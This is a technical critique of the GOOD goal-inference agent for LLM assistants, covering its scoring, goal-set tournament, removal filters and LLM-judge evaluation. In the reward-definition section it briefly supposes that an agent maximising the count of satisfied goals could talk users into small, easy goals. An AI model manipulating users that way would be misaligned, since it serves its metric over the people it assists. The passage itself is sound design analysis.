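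The wording of the proposal prompt causes a different problem. The LLM receives the current list, the transcript and the task, with an instruction to propose "possible actions the robot can take" to add to the list. In a shopping conversation, it is likely to propose actions such as "add strawberries" and "add gluten-free flour". The user may want both, but the scoring treats them as competing alternatives.

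Acting on the top *k* goals reduces this problem, because the agent needs only their order and can pursue several at once. But a fixed *k* is a crude substitute for a separate probability for each goal. When *k* is three, the agent receives two goals it should ignore if the user wants only one thing, and has to postpone three goals if the user wants six.

### Two ways to remove a goal

One way to remove a goal is to ask an LLM. It receives the goal list, the task and the transcript, and returns any actions that the robot shouldn't take. The prompt doesn't include the scores, so this check is separate from the role-play. The check can remove a goal as soon as the user contradicts it, and it is the only step that can catch an unsafe goal, such as an almond cake for someone who has just mentioned a nut allergy. The user's words might also make almond cake improbable, but a probable goal can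 still be unsafe, because people can ask for dangerous things.

The agent also removes any goal that has been the least likely on the list for more than *n* rounds. Waiting several rounds prevents a single odd reply from removing a goal. But the rule is based on rank, and some goal always ranks last, even when the user wants everything on the list. Suppose the list contains flour, eggs and sugar, and the user spends several rounds discussing decorations. If the same ingredient ranks last for more than *n* of those rounds, the agent will delete it even though the cake needs it.

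Goals that apply throughout the conversation are especially at risk of being removed, because the score depends only on the latest reply. A user who says "no dairy" at the start may not mention it again, and that goal does little to explain later remarks about candles or icing. A higher *n* reduces this risk but keeps bad goals on the list for longer, and each goal requires two queries per round. An agent could avoid the trade-off by removing a goal only when it scored well below the placeholder, since that would mean the user's words were evidence against the goal.

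### One goal in several wordings

An LLM can easily propose "I want cocoa", "I want hot chocolate" and "I want a warm chocolate drink" as three separate goals. The proposal prompt includes the existing list, which may discourage repeats, but the pseudocode has no step for merging similar goals. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes a well-known problem that similar wordings cause when a language model chooses among written answers.

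Their example is a question about what a man should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but a model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which means nearly the same but isn't one of the options, and this leaves less for "whirlpool bath". *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) explains that a model can give the right concept more total probability than any wrong one and still rank its listed wording below a wrong option.

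GOOD avoids this form of the problem because it estimates how likely the user's words are given the goal, so it doesn't compare the probabilities of the goals' own wordings. Holtzman and colleagues show the difference with the sentence "The bar closed because it was 3 AM." When GPT-3 scored the reason, "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about -16 and "it was 3:30AM" about -20, which makes the first more than 50 times as likely, although the two explanations are almost the same. When GPT-3 scored "the bar closed" after each reason, the log-probability was about -12 both times.

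Paraphrases still distort GOOD's shares, because each entry on the list gets the same prior. With two more wordings of cocoa and the reply "something sweet":

| Entry | Log-likelihood | Share with one wording | Share with three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| I want cocoa | -8 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| I want hot chocolate | -8.2 | | 0.30 |
| I want a warm chocolate drink | -8.3 | | 0.27 |
| I want noodles | -14 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
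| Unspecified | -10 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

The share for "I want cocoa" falls by more than half, so an agent that acts only when a goal reaches 0.5 would no longer act, even though the user has said nothing to cast doubt on chocolate. The wish's total share rises from 0.88 to 0.95, because its three wordings give it three times the prior probability.

Paraphrases can't make the placeholder win in GOOD's pseudocode, because the agent compares entries one at a time and a new wording doesn't lower the log-likelihood of an old one. They can if an agent gives the placeholder a fixed prior instead. Suppose the placeholder gets half of the prior and the listed goals divide the other half equally. If the list contains noodles and seven wordings of cocoa, and each cocoa wording scores -8, each wording ends up with a probability of 0.12 and the placeholder with 0.13. The agent would conclude that the right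 goal was missing, although the seven wordings together have a probability of 0.87. If it then proposed more wordings of cocoa, each share would shrink further and the placeholder would keep winning.

In GOOD, paraphrases do more damage in the steps after the ranking. If *k* is three, the three chocolate drinks fill all the places, and a goal such as "add marshmallows" never reaches the part of the agent that acts. Paraphrases can also delay the removal of a bad goal. If "I want noodles" and "I want ramen" take turns in last place, each takes about twice as long to reach the limit of *n* rounds. Removing duplicates, as BED-LLM does, would help with both problems.

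### The thesis experiments

Ma and colleagues first tested the scoring on its own. They used multiple-choice questions, with the answer options standing in for goals, and checked whether the method ranked the correct option first.

| Scoring model | Accuracy with the placeholder | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 94.4% | 93.2% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 88.3% | 86.4% |

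The smaller model did about six points better, which fits the finding of Naous and colleagues that larger assistant models are not reliably better at playing a user. The placeholder made little difference to either model.

These accuracies are high, but the test resembled a game of 20 Questions, which is easier than a real conversation, and the correct answer was already on the list. Ma and colleagues ran a similar test on 30 questions when they revised GOOD to rank goals by comparing them in pairs. The new method was right every time when the list was guaranteed to include the correct answer. When an LLM had to generate the options, accuracy fell to about a third, and the other methods they tried did no better. A good ranking method is therefore of little use to an agent that writes its own list if the proposals are poor.

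An LLM played the user in tests of the full agent, working from a written profile in each of two settings. Ten profiles were for a text-based grocery shop, where the agent filled a cart and bought the contents. Five were for AI2-THOR, a simulated home in which a robot moves objects and operates appliances. The robot teleported to each object, and its pick-up action opened any cupboard in the way, so these tests measured whether the agent chose suitable actions rather than whether the robot could physically carry them out.

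Ma and colleagues compared the agent with two simplified versions. The *No Inference Baseline* kept a goal list but asked an LLM which goals were most and least likely instead of scoring them by role-play. The *No Goals Baseline* had no list and chose its actions from the transcript and the latest reply. An LLM judge rated the final carts and action lists out of 3 over five trials. Its written instructions were to ignore inefficiency, so a robot lost no points for taking a roundabout route to the right result.

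GOOD beat the No Inference Baseline in both settings. This is reasonable evidence that role-play scoring picks better goals from a list than asking the model directly, at least when an LLM simulates the users, as it did in both settings. The figures from Naous and colleagues suggest that real users' messages are harder for an assistant model to predict.

It is less clear whether the agent needed a list at all. The LLM judge also preferred GOOD to the No Goals Baseline, but human ratings showed no significant improvement. The two sets of human evaluations had only 13 and 19 evaluations, too few to detect anything but a large difference. The list may still have helped, but the evidence that it did comes from the LLM judge's scores.

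## The revised GOOD agent: competing sets of goals

The first GOOD agent ranked "add strawberries" against "add gluten-free flour", although a user may want both. In the revised agent, each entry on the list is a set of up to eight goals, and the sets compete with each other. Ma and colleagues posted this version in August 2025 as *Open-Universe Assistance Games*, then revised it again under its present title, *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*.

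### The open-universe assistance game

The *open-universe assistance game* replaces the one fixed preference of a standard assistance game with a set of goals that can change in size and content from turn to turn. Ma and colleagues adapted the idea from planning models for agents that don't know how many objects exist, such as a shopping agent that doesn't know what the shop stocks.

Let $G_t$ be the user's active goals at turn $t$, and let $S_g$ contain every state of the world that satisfies goal $g$. For "add flour", $S_g$ contains every state with flour in the cart. The reward is the number of active goals that the current state $s_t$ satisfies:

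$$r(s_t, G_t) = \left|\{\, g \in G_t : s_t \in S_g \,\}\right|$$

If the user wants a cake that is vanilla, dairy-free and big enough for 12 people, a cart with a dairy-free vanilla mix for six earns a reward of 2. The game also has a probability distribution over the user's next set of goals, so users can change their minds as a normal part of play.

The number of satisfied goals is a crude measure of what people want. A cart that satisfies nine of ten goals but ignores a nut allergy gets a higher reward than a safe cart that satisfies eight. An agent that maximised the count would also benefit from talking the user into small goals that are easy to satisfy. GOOD never computes this reward, so these are problems with the definition rather than observed behaviour.

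Nobody can solve the game exactly, because a goal can be any sentence. Ma and colleagues use LLMs to approximate each step and "make no claims of optimality or convergence". The agent is therefore not guaranteed to find the right goals, however long the conversation lasts.

### Proposing and removing whole sets

The list starts with the placeholder goal, now called "Baseline". To propose new sets, an LLM reads the transcript and the current list and writes a couple of sets that differ from the existing ones. A set can mix vague goals with specific ones, and it can include things that the user hasn't mentioned but might plausibly want. After the user says "no dairy", the list might look like this invented example:

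| Set | Goals |
|---|---|
| Baseline | none of the sets below |
| A | vanilla cake; enough for 12; butter; whole milk; candles |
| B | vanilla cake; enough for 12; no dairy; oat milk; candles |
| C | vanilla cake; enough for 12; no dairy; boxed mix; dairy-free frosting |

A second LLM call removes sets that have become irrelevant, unreasonable, unsafe or very repetitive. The prompt protects the placeholder from removal and forbids the LLM to consolidate sets. The ban on consolidation stops the LLM from combining the goals for several cakes into one long set, but it also means that the agent can't correct a single goal. To take the butter out of set A, the agent has to delete the whole set and rely on a new one, such as B, whose score starts from scratch. If set A had already won several comparisons, the agent loses that evidence, even though most of it probably supported the vanilla cake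 and the twelve guests rather than the butter. The HIS dialogue system avoided this kind of loss by merging partitions.

The sets aren't always incompatible either. The proposal prompt allows sets that describe the same wish at different levels of detail, so "vanilla cake for 12" and "flour, sugar, oat milk" could both be right. Ranking such sets against each other makes compatible goals compete, which is the problem goal sets were meant to solve.

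If the conversation exceeds the model's context limit, the agent clears the goal list after the current turn. Ten sets of eight short goals take up only a few hundred words, so clearing them frees little space if the transcript filled the context. The agent also clears the list late in a conversation, when it contains the most information.

### Satisfied goals and "no dairy"

In Ma and colleagues' grocery example, the agent removes a goal once the matching items are in the cart. This makes sense for flour, because it stops the agent from buying a second bag. But the same rule would immediately remove "no dairy", which an empty cart already satisfies. The reward counts only active goals, so the agent would then lose no reward by adding butter.

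The prompts don't apply this rule strictly. The removal prompt doesn't list "already achieved" as a reason to delete a set, and Ma and colleagues mention achievement only as one possible reason a goal stops being relevant. The agent also removes whole sets, so "no dairy" stays on the list as long as its set does. The planner, the LLM that chooses actions, still receives the user's original words in the transcript. These safeguards may often be enough, but they depend on an LLM accounting for the condition each time.

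In the programming language described in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, an agent can adopt a goal only if it doesn't believe the goal is already achieved. It would therefore refuse "no dairy" while the cart is empty. It could adopt the set "flour and no dairy" as a single goal, because that combination isn't true yet. If somebody added butter, the agent would then have a goal to make the cart dairy-free. Once the cart contained flour and no dairy, however, the combined goal would be achieved and the agent could drop it, leaving "no dairy" unprotected.

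The other goals in a GOOD set can protect "no dairy" in the same way, but only until they are finished. The condition is therefore most at risk near the end of the shopping trip, when the user might ask for something to serve with the cake. A safer design would label "no dairy" as a condition and check every purchase against it until checkout. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* makes a similar change by letting a satisfied goal reappear when something violates it. This needs only a small change to the formal model, and the time to check an agent's program still grows polynomially.

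### Two ways to rank the sets

Ma and colleagues tested two ways to rank the goal sets. In *prompt inference*, an LLM picks the most likely set from the whole list, and a separate call for each set decides whether to remove it. The planner receives only the top-ranked set.

In *probabilistic inference*, the agent runs a tournament among the sets. An LLM reads the transcript and two of the sets, and chooses the one that better represents what the user wants. It can also answer that both are equally likely or equally unlikely. If one set is the placeholder, the LLM should choose it when the other is unlikely. The tournament replaces the role-play scoring of the first version.

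Each set has a win score $\alpha$ and a loss score $\beta$, which both start at 1. The results of each comparison change them as follows:

| The LLM's answer | Change in scores |
|---|---|
| One set is more likely | winner's $\alpha$ rises by 2, loser's $\beta$ rises by 2 |
| Both are equally likely | each set's $\alpha$ rises by 1 |
| Both are equally unlikely | each set's $\beta$ rises by 1 |

The agent uses the two scores as the parameters of a *Beta distribution*, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a success rate. Here the success rate is the share of comparisons that the set would win. The mean and variance are

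$$\mu = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{\alpha\beta}{(\alpha+\beta)^2(\alpha+\beta+1)}$$

At the default settings, the agent treats a set as certain if the mean is at least 0.85 and the variance is below 0.02. The planner may act only on sets that are certain, but it can ask the user about the others. The means and variances also go to the LLM that picks the next conversation topic. This improves on the first GOOD agent, whose list did not affect its questions.

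### What a set needs to pass

The table applies the two tests to several possible records.

| Record | Scores | Mean | Variance | Certain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No comparisons | Beta(1, 1) | 0.500 | 0.083 | no |
| 2 wins | Beta(5, 1) | 0.833 | 0.020 | no |
| 3 wins | Beta(7, 1) | 0.875 | 0.012 | yes |
| 3 wins, 1 loss | Beta(7, 3) | 0.700 | 0.019 | no |
| 7 wins, 1 loss | Beta(15, 3) | 0.833 | 0.007 | no |
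| 8 wins, 1 loss | Beta(17, 3) | 0.850 | 0.006 | yes |
| 5 ties, both likely | Beta(6, 1) | 0.857 | 0.015 | yes |

A set with no losses needs three wins to reach the 0.85 threshold, and a set with one loss needs eight. Eight wins and one loss give a mean of exactly 0.85, which is enough under the pseudocode. The prose, however, describes a mean that "exceeds" the threshold, which would require a ninth win.

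The variance test has no effect at these settings, because every set that passes the mean test also passes the variance test. To see why, rewrite the variance as

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\alpha+\beta+1}$$

If $\mu$ is at least 0.85, the numerator is at most $0.85 \times 0.15 = 0.1275$. A mean that high also requires $\alpha$ to be at least 5.67 times $\beta$, and $\beta$ is at least 1, so the denominator is at least 7.67. The variance is therefore at most about 0.017, which is below the limit of 0.02. With a limit of 0.01, three wins would no longer be enough.

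The agent compares only a 30 percent sample of the pairs of sets, which saves time but leaves little evidence for each set. Ten sets form 45 pairs, so the agent makes 13 or 14 comparisons per round, and each set takes part in about 2.7 of them on average. A set needs at least three comparisons to pass. If the agent picks the pairs at random, a given set gets that many in only slightly more than half of all rounds, so even a set that would beat every other set often can't pass until a later round.

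How long it waits depends on whether scores carry over from one round to the next. The pseudocode returns the scores and never resets them, which implies that they carry over, but Ma and colleagues don't say so. If the agent did reset them, one loss would almost always disqualify a set for that round. To avoid that in a list of ten, the set would have to meet all nine others and beat eight of them.

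Carrying scores over lets a set recover, but it also keeps old verdicts alive after a goal shift. Suppose a set for vanilla cake has eight wins and no losses when the user asks for lemon instead. After its first loss, its mean is still 0.85, so the planner can continue buying for a vanilla cake. The second loss raises its loss score to 5, and the agent removes any set that reaches 5. (In the August 2025 version the limit was 7, or three losses.)

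This limit removes outdated sets quickly, but it applies no matter how many comparisons a set has won. If the LLM wrongly decided against the right set in one comparison out of ten, that set would reach its second loss after 20 comparisons on average, or seven to eight rounds if the list holds ten sets. Ma and colleagues allow conversations of up to 30 rounds, so the agent could easily remove the right set during a long conversation. It could propose the set again, but the new copy would start with no wins.

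### How far to trust the comparisons

Ma and colleagues chose pairwise comparisons because earlier studies had found that LLM judgements are more stable and accurate when they compare two options. But more recently, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* that adding distracting features that LLM judges tend to favour flipped about 35 percent of pairwise preferences, compared with only 9 percent when the judges scored each answer separately. A longer or better-worded goal set could similarly have an advantage over a more accurate one.

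Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two models to compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. One was GPT-4.1-mini, which Ma and colleagues also used to compare goal sets. On average, 13.9 percent of its verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict on that pair. If the right goal set wrongly lost that often, it would win three comparisons in a row only 64 percent of the time. The real chance of three wins may well be higher, since Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality and used a temperature of 1, which makes a model's output more random. GOOD used a temperature of 0, which made verdicts in Yagubyan's tests more consistent, though they still varied.

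The judges in that study often picked a winner even when their separate scores for the two answers were almost the same. In GOOD, this could make a set look certain by luck. If ten sets were equally good and the LLM chose between them at random, each set with three comparisons would have a one in eight chance of winning all three.

Ties can also make the agent treat several rival goals as certain. Suppose the list contains several different cakes and the LLM correctly answers that they are all equally likely. Each tie adds to both win scores, so after five ties each, every cake has a mean of 0.857 and counts as certain. The planner could then buy ingredients for all of them, although the comparisons gave it no reason to prefer any one. The mean estimates how often a set wins, and several rivals can have high win rates at the same time. Probabilities for rival goals would have to sum to one,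 so at most one of them could be above 0.5. The tie rule does stop paraphrases from lowering each other's probability, as they did in the first GOOD agent.

A high win rate also doesn't mean that the user wants every goal in the set. If a set contains eight independent goals and there is a 90 percent chance that the user wants each one, the chance that the user wants all eight is only 43 percent. Such a set might still beat every alternative on the list. Adding a goal can never make it more likely that the user wants everything in the set, but it can make the set look more complete, which may help it win because the criterion in the comparison prompt is which set is "more representative".

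### Acting once a set is certain

Schmidt Sciences describes GOOD as an agent that acts only when it has reduced its uncertainty about the user's goals. A fixed threshold is a simple way to do this, but it doesn't account for the consequences of a mistake. If every plausible set of goals includes oat milk but none has reached the 0.85 threshold, the planner is instructed to hold back, even though buying the oat milk would be safe. The agent also requires the same level of certainty for choosing sprinkles as for buying food for someone with an allergy.

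Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, criticise agents that keep asking questions until they reach a threshold. Their agent, REVOIR, asks only when the expected improvement to its next action exceeds a penalty for asking. It keeps a short list of possible intents in plain language, and an LLM rates how well each one fits the conversation. To evaluate a question, REVOIR simulates the answers that users with these intents might give. For each answer, it updates its beliefs and estimates the value of its best action. It then subtracts the penalty for asking and answering, and compares the result with the value of acting immediately.

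REVOIR can also account for the chance that a user will correct a mistake later. If corrections are easy, it often acts first, which would suit a shopping cart, since the user can remove an item before paying. On ADAPT, a test of household planning, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the users' preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues didn't compare REVOIR with GOOD, so these results support the approach in general but don't show which agent is better.

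Rating each candidate separately also scales better than a tournament, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. Ten candidates require 10 ratings or 13 or 14 comparisons, while 30 candidates require 30 ratings or about 130 comparisons.

### Testing the ranking by itself

In Ma and colleagues' test on 30 questions, the tournament's score fell from 100 percent to 33.3 percent when an LLM had to generate the candidates. The Full Context Baseline scored 36.7 percent, a difference of only one question, so neither method did clearly better.

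In the first version of the test, the list always includes the right answer, so the test measures only whether the LLM can recognise it among alternatives. A perfect score on 30 questions is good evidence that it usually can, although a method with a true error rate of 10 percent would still get a perfect score about 4 percent of the time. The second version measures how well the LLM both proposes and ranks answers, which is closer to the agent's real task. If the ranking was still perfect, the right answer was on the generated list only a third of the time. But some of the errors may have come from the ranking, since an LLM can generate wrong answers that are harder to rule out than those in the first version.

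The results suggest that proposing sets of goals is the weakest part of the agent. They don't show how the scores change over a long conversation, because neither version involves a user who changes their mind or sets that are partly right.

### Performance and cost on full tasks

The August 2025 version tested complete agents with ten simulated grocery shoppers and four simulated users of the AI2-THOR household robot. GPT-4o-mini played the users, with instructions not to reveal their preferences too quickly. The table shows the average score from an LLM judge, as a percentage of the maximum, and the average time for a whole run.

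| Task and model | Full Context Baseline | GOOD, tournament | GOOD, prompt inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery, GPT-4.1-mini | 75.5 (3.9 min) | 80.4 (5.6 min) | 84.1 (7.7 min) |
| Grocery, o4-mini | 78.3 (3.7 min) | 82.7 (10.2 min) | 78.3 (43.1 min) |
| Robot, GPT-4.1-mini | 31.5 (4.1 min) | 66.4 (13.9 min) | 54.0 (16.5 min) |
| Robot, o4-mini | 44.6 (4.3 min) | 69.2 (19.5 min) | 66.8 (54.2 min) |

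The tournament version beat the baseline in every row. It scored four to five points higher on groceries and 25 to 35 points higher on robot tasks, and human raters also preferred GOOD on both. The runs took 1.4 to 4.5 times as long. Prompt inference was slower still, probably because it checks each set for removal in a separate call, while the tournament runs its comparisons in parallel batches. A 54-minute wait would be hard to justify for arranging a desk or making breakfast.

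On robot tasks, the Full Context Baseline often talked to the user for too long, repeated unhelpful actions and sometimes got stuck. The list may therefore have helped mainly by keeping the planner focused on what to do next, and less by finding wishes that the baseline had missed. Ma and colleagues' error margins come from repeated runs with the same users, so they are weak evidence of how much the results would change with different users, and four robot profiles is a very small sample.

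The current version adds a *Summary Context Baseline*, whose planner reads a short summary of the conversation instead of the transcript. This control helps show whether an agent needs competing goal sets or just a clear restatement of what the user has said. The current version also adds 15 coding tasks. In ten of them, the agent writes Python functions from scratch. In four of those ten, the users want the same function but have different preferences about things like variable names and comments, while the other six tasks ask for various functions. In the remaining five coding tasks, the agent fixes real GitHub issues that each involve a single file and should take less than 15 minutes.

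Ma and colleagues found that at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat the baselines. This is encouraging, but weaker than a win for a single configuration chosen in advance, because GOOD had more than one chance to succeed. In the August results for groceries, prompt inference worked better with GPT-4.1-mini and the tournament worked better with o4-mini, so a developer couldn't have used one model's results to choose the method for the other.

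An agent could also forget a condition such as "no nuts" or "no dairy" and still get a high grocery score. In the current version, essential ingredients make up 40 percent of a cart's score, useful additions 20 percent, extras 10 percent and the absence of forbidden items 30 percent. A single forbidden item cuts the score for that last part from 10 to 3. One of the simulated shoppers is allergic to nuts. If the agent bought everything on her list and added a bag of peanuts, the cart would score 7.9, which the judge rounds to 8 out of 10. A nut-free cart missing four of her eight essential ingredients would also score 8.

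## How GOOD's additions and removals were judged

GOOD's goal updates go through two checks. While the agent runs, an LLM filter removes goal sets that look unreasonable, which affects what the agent does next. After the run, an LLM judge reads a record of the changes and scores how reasonable they were. These scores affect only the results that Ma and colleagues report.

### The filter inside the loop

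The filter's prompt lists four grounds for removing a goal set, which are that it is irrelevant, unreasonable, unsafe or very repetitive. The prompt also includes the instruction "You should always propose to remove other goal lists other than the Baseline."

Ma and colleagues probably meant that the LLM may remove any set except the placeholder. Read literally, the sentence requires a removal every time, even when every set is reasonable, and the prompt doesn't offer "none" as an answer. A later sentence allows the LLM to remove sets only if their elements are "unrelated or unsafe", so a set that merely repeats another would have to stay. The LLM has to reconcile these instructions by itself.

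Even mild pressure to delete something adds up over many rounds. Suppose the filter removes one of ten reasonable sets at random each round, and the agent replaces it with a new guess. The right set has a 90 percent chance of surviving one round but only a 35 percent chance of surviving ten. A real LLM would usually remove a less plausible set, so the true risk should be lower. But early in a conversation, when the user has said little, several sets may look equally plausible, which makes the choice close to random. The proposal prompt doesn't list past deletions, so the same set could be added and removed several times.

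The version of GOOD that uses prompt inference checks one set per call. Its prompt repeats the instruction to always propose removals, but ends with an explicit choice between 0 (keep) and 1 (remove), which should reduce the pressure to remove. One of the grounds for removal is that a set repeats another, but the LLM can't detect this because it is given only the set it is checking.

### What the judge scores after the run

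The judge gives each run two scores from 0 to 10. *Goal update reasonableness* measures how well the conversation justifies the additions and removals in each round. *Goal action coherence* measures how clearly the agent's actions follow from its goals. For both scores, the judge receives the user's profile, the task, the full transcript and a trace of the agent's goal reasoning. GOOD's trace includes its beliefs and the sets it added and removed.

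An agent can get a high coherence score for doing the wrong thing. If it wrongly believes that the user wants a chocolate cake, buying cocoa is consistent with its goals. The judge's prompt includes a question about whether the agent's beliefs can explain its incorrect actions. A high score helps a developer trace the mistake to the goal list rather than the planner, but it doesn't show that the agent understood the user.

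The reasonableness score comes closer to answering that question, but the judge has information that the agent didn't. It reads the whole transcript, so an addition in round 2 can look justified because of something the user said in round 8. It also reads the user's profile. For example, the profile of one simulated shopper, Zoe, names lemon drizzle as her usual cake. If the agent adds "lemon drizzle cake" before Zoe mentions lemon, the addition is a lucky guess, but the judge can see from the profile that it is correct. A stricter test would leave out the profile and show the judge only the conversation up to the round being judged.

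A single score for a whole run can also hide a serious mistake. An agent might make 40 sensible changes, drop a nut allergy in another, and still deserve a high score on average. Agents that make very few changes also have an advantage, since one safe addition gives the judge nothing to criticise.

### The handicap for agents without a list

Ma and colleagues plot both goal scores without printing exact values. They report that GOOD scores higher than the Full Context and Summary Context Baselines, but describe this gap as expected by design. Neither baseline keeps a goal list, so its trace contains no additions or removals. The reasonableness prompt instructs the judge to lower the score for this because nobody can verify goal reasoning that isn't visible. The coherence prompt also counts a lack of explicit reasoning as a failure.

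Users and developers can't correct a goal they can't see, which is a good argument for valuing a visible list. But no LLM judge is needed to establish that GOOD has a list and the baselines don't. The gap in scores combines that difference with the judge's assessment of GOOD's actual updates, and the plots don't show how much each contributed.

The Summary Context Baseline would allow a fairer comparison. Ma and colleagues class it as having no explicit goal tracking, but a person could read and check its summaries too. If the judge scored how well the baseline updated its summary each turn, the result would show whether competing goal sets record a user's wishes better than an ordinary summary does.

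Both versions of GOOD have lists, so comparing them avoids the main problem. But the judge may not be given equivalent traces, because Ma and colleagues leave predicted next actions out of the trace for a "no-inference" version, which appears to be the one with prompt inference.

### Justified updates that miss a goal

An agent's list of goals can lack something important even when every change the agent made was justified. Suppose the user says "no dairy, and we need candles" and the agent adds only "candles". The conversation fully supports that addition. But the trace has no entry for the omitted "no dairy", and the judge's prompt covers only the changes the agent made.

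LLM judges often miss omissions even when asked to look for them. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on clinical notes written from medical consultations. They paired complete notes with copies containing one error and had a judge score each note against the transcript. Across eight judge designs, the judge ranked the flawed note lower in 79 to 94 percent of pairs when the error was something added or altered, counting ties as half. For omissions, the figure was 50 to 63 percent, and guessing would give 50. When asked for a yes-or-no verdict on completeness as well as accuracy, the judge flagged 40 to 42 percent of the notes with omissions, but also 32 percent of the complete ones.

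The judges did better when Fox and colleagues had an LLM first list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one was in the note, but they still missed most of the notes with omissions. One version caught 25 percent of those notes and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the complete ones. Another caught 37 percent and wrongly flagged 6 percent.

A goal list is much shorter than a clinical note, so omissions may be easier for GOOD's judge to detect. Researchers could test this with the paired design by deleting every mention of "no dairy" from the goal sets in a good run's trace, then having the judge score both the original and the edited trace. If the scores are the same, the judge can't detect the kind of mistake that would matter most to someone with a dairy allergy.

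### What the human ratings cover

Ma and colleagues use human ratings to argue that the LLM judge is a reasonable substitute for people. They recruited raters through Prolific, an online research platform, and gave them the same rubrics as the judge. The raters scored carts, robot actions and conversations, but not goal updates, so there is no human check on either goal score.

The rubrics also differ from the current ones. The human raters gave each cart an overall score out of 10, whereas the judge in the current version counts essential, optional and forbidden ingredients and combines the counts using fixed weights. The table shows the average ratings as percentages.

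| What was rated | Rater | Full Context Baseline | GOOD, tournament | GOOD, prompt inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery carts | Humans | 65.1 | 74.8 | 76.8 |
| | LLM judge | 76.2 | 81.6 | 83.8 |
| Robot actions | Humans | 43.8 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| | LLM judge | 29.1 | 75.9 | 48.1 |
| Grocery conversations | Humans | 68.6 | 75.8 | 72.4 |
| | LLM judge | 76.9 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
| Robot conversations | Humans | 66.5 | 87.2 | 88.6 |
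| | LLM judge | 84.6 | 89.1 | 86.9 |

The baseline comes last in every row, so GOOD did better overall in both the judge's scores and the human ratings. The two sets of scores differ on how much the ranking method matters. On robot actions, the two versions of GOOD are less than 2 points apart in the human ratings but 28 points apart in the judge's scores, so a developer who relied on the judge would think that the tournament was far better.

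Ma and colleagues report correlations between the human and LLM ratings of 0.99 for carts and 0.85 for robot actions. Correlating the three averages in each row reproduces both figures, so each correlation appears to rest on only three points. With three points, if the two sets of ratings were unrelated and normally distributed, a correlation of at least 0.85, positive or negative, would occur about 35 percent of the time, and one of at least 0.99 about 9 percent of the time. Correlating the scores of individual carts would be more informative, because it would show whether the LLM judge can tell an agent's good carts from its bad ones.

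Two sets of ratings can also correlate highly but produce different rankings. The average ratings for robot conversations have a correlation of 0.84, but the humans rated prompt inference higher and the LLM judge rated the tournament higher. For grocery conversations, the humans rated the tournament higher and the judge rated prompt inference higher. Ma and colleagues nevertheless state in the table's caption that the human and LLM rankings match. The differences are small and some are within the margin of error, so they don't prove that the judge was wrong. But the judge and the humans prefer the same version of GOOD in only two of the four comparisons, which is no better than chance.

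A judge's agreement with people also depends on who does the rating. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores with two sets of ratings for the same 1,600 summaries. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so random noise doesn't explain the difference. The best raters of goal updates would be the users themselves, but GOOD's experiments had only simulated users.

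In the August 2025 experiments, Ma and colleagues had the judge score each trial three times, which reduces random variation but not a bias that all three scores share. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that consistent judges were often severely biased towards answers in a particular position. In all 21 models tested, simple agreement was also 33 to 41 percentage points higher than agreement corrected for chance.

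### Counting missed additions and wrongful removals

A stronger check would compare the agent's list with a reference list of what the user has asked for after each message. Annotators could write the reference from the transcript, without seeing the agent's list. Researchers could then calculate two standard measures, once for additions and once for removals:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct changes}}{\text{changes the agent made}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct changes}}{\text{changes it should have made}}$$

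Missed additions lower the recall for additions, and wrongful removals lower the precision for removals. Here is an invented conversation with two agents that keep simple lists of concurrent goals:

| The user's message | Reference | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "vanilla cake for 12" | add vanilla; add enough for 12 | adds both | adds both |
| "no dairy, and we need candles" | add no dairy; add candles | adds candles | adds both |
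| "make it lemon instead" | remove vanilla; add lemon | removes vanilla; adds lemon | adds lemon |
| "forget the candles" | remove candles | removes candles and enough for 12 | does nothing |

The user ends up wanting a dairy-free lemon cake for 12. Agent A's final list contains only "lemon", while agent B's still contains all five goals.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of additions | 4/4 | 5/5 |
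| Recall of additions | 4/5 | 5/5 |
| Precision of removals | 2/3 | no removals |
| Recall of removals | 2/2 | 0/2 |
| Correct share of the final list | 1/1 | 3/5 |
| Share of the user's goals on the final list | 1/3 | 3/3 |

Six of agent A's seven changes are justified, but it has lost two of the three things the user wants. All of agent B's changes are justified, so a judge who looks only at those changes might give it full marks, even though the agent would still buy candles and the ingredients for two cakes.

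Researchers who test agents' long-term memory already count errors this way. *HaluMem* (2025) uses recall to measure missed facts and precision to measure incorrect entries. *MemGuard* (2026) classes each required update as correct, hallucinated or omitted. *WorldMemArena* (2026) describes recall as "blind to garbage", because an agent that stores the whole conversation gets an excellent score. *WorldMemArena* gives half credit when an agent records a new fact but keeps the old one, so agent B would earn half a point for the switch to lemon.

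Counting each change in the turn where it belongs also shows when an error happened. Researchers on dialogue systems often use *joint goal accuracy*, which treats a turn as correct only if the entire list is right. Agent A would be right in one turn out of four, because it fails to add "no dairy" in the second turn and its list stays wrong from then on. *Average goal accuracy* measures the share of the user's goals that are on the list at each turn, which gives agent B a perfect score in every turn. *Towards Fair Evaluation of Dialogue State Tracking* (2022) criticises that measure for ignoring extra entries, and for letting correct entries from earlier turns hide a turn that the system got completely wrong. *Granular Change Accuracy* (2024) criticises another measure because a single error cancels everything else the system got right in the same turn.

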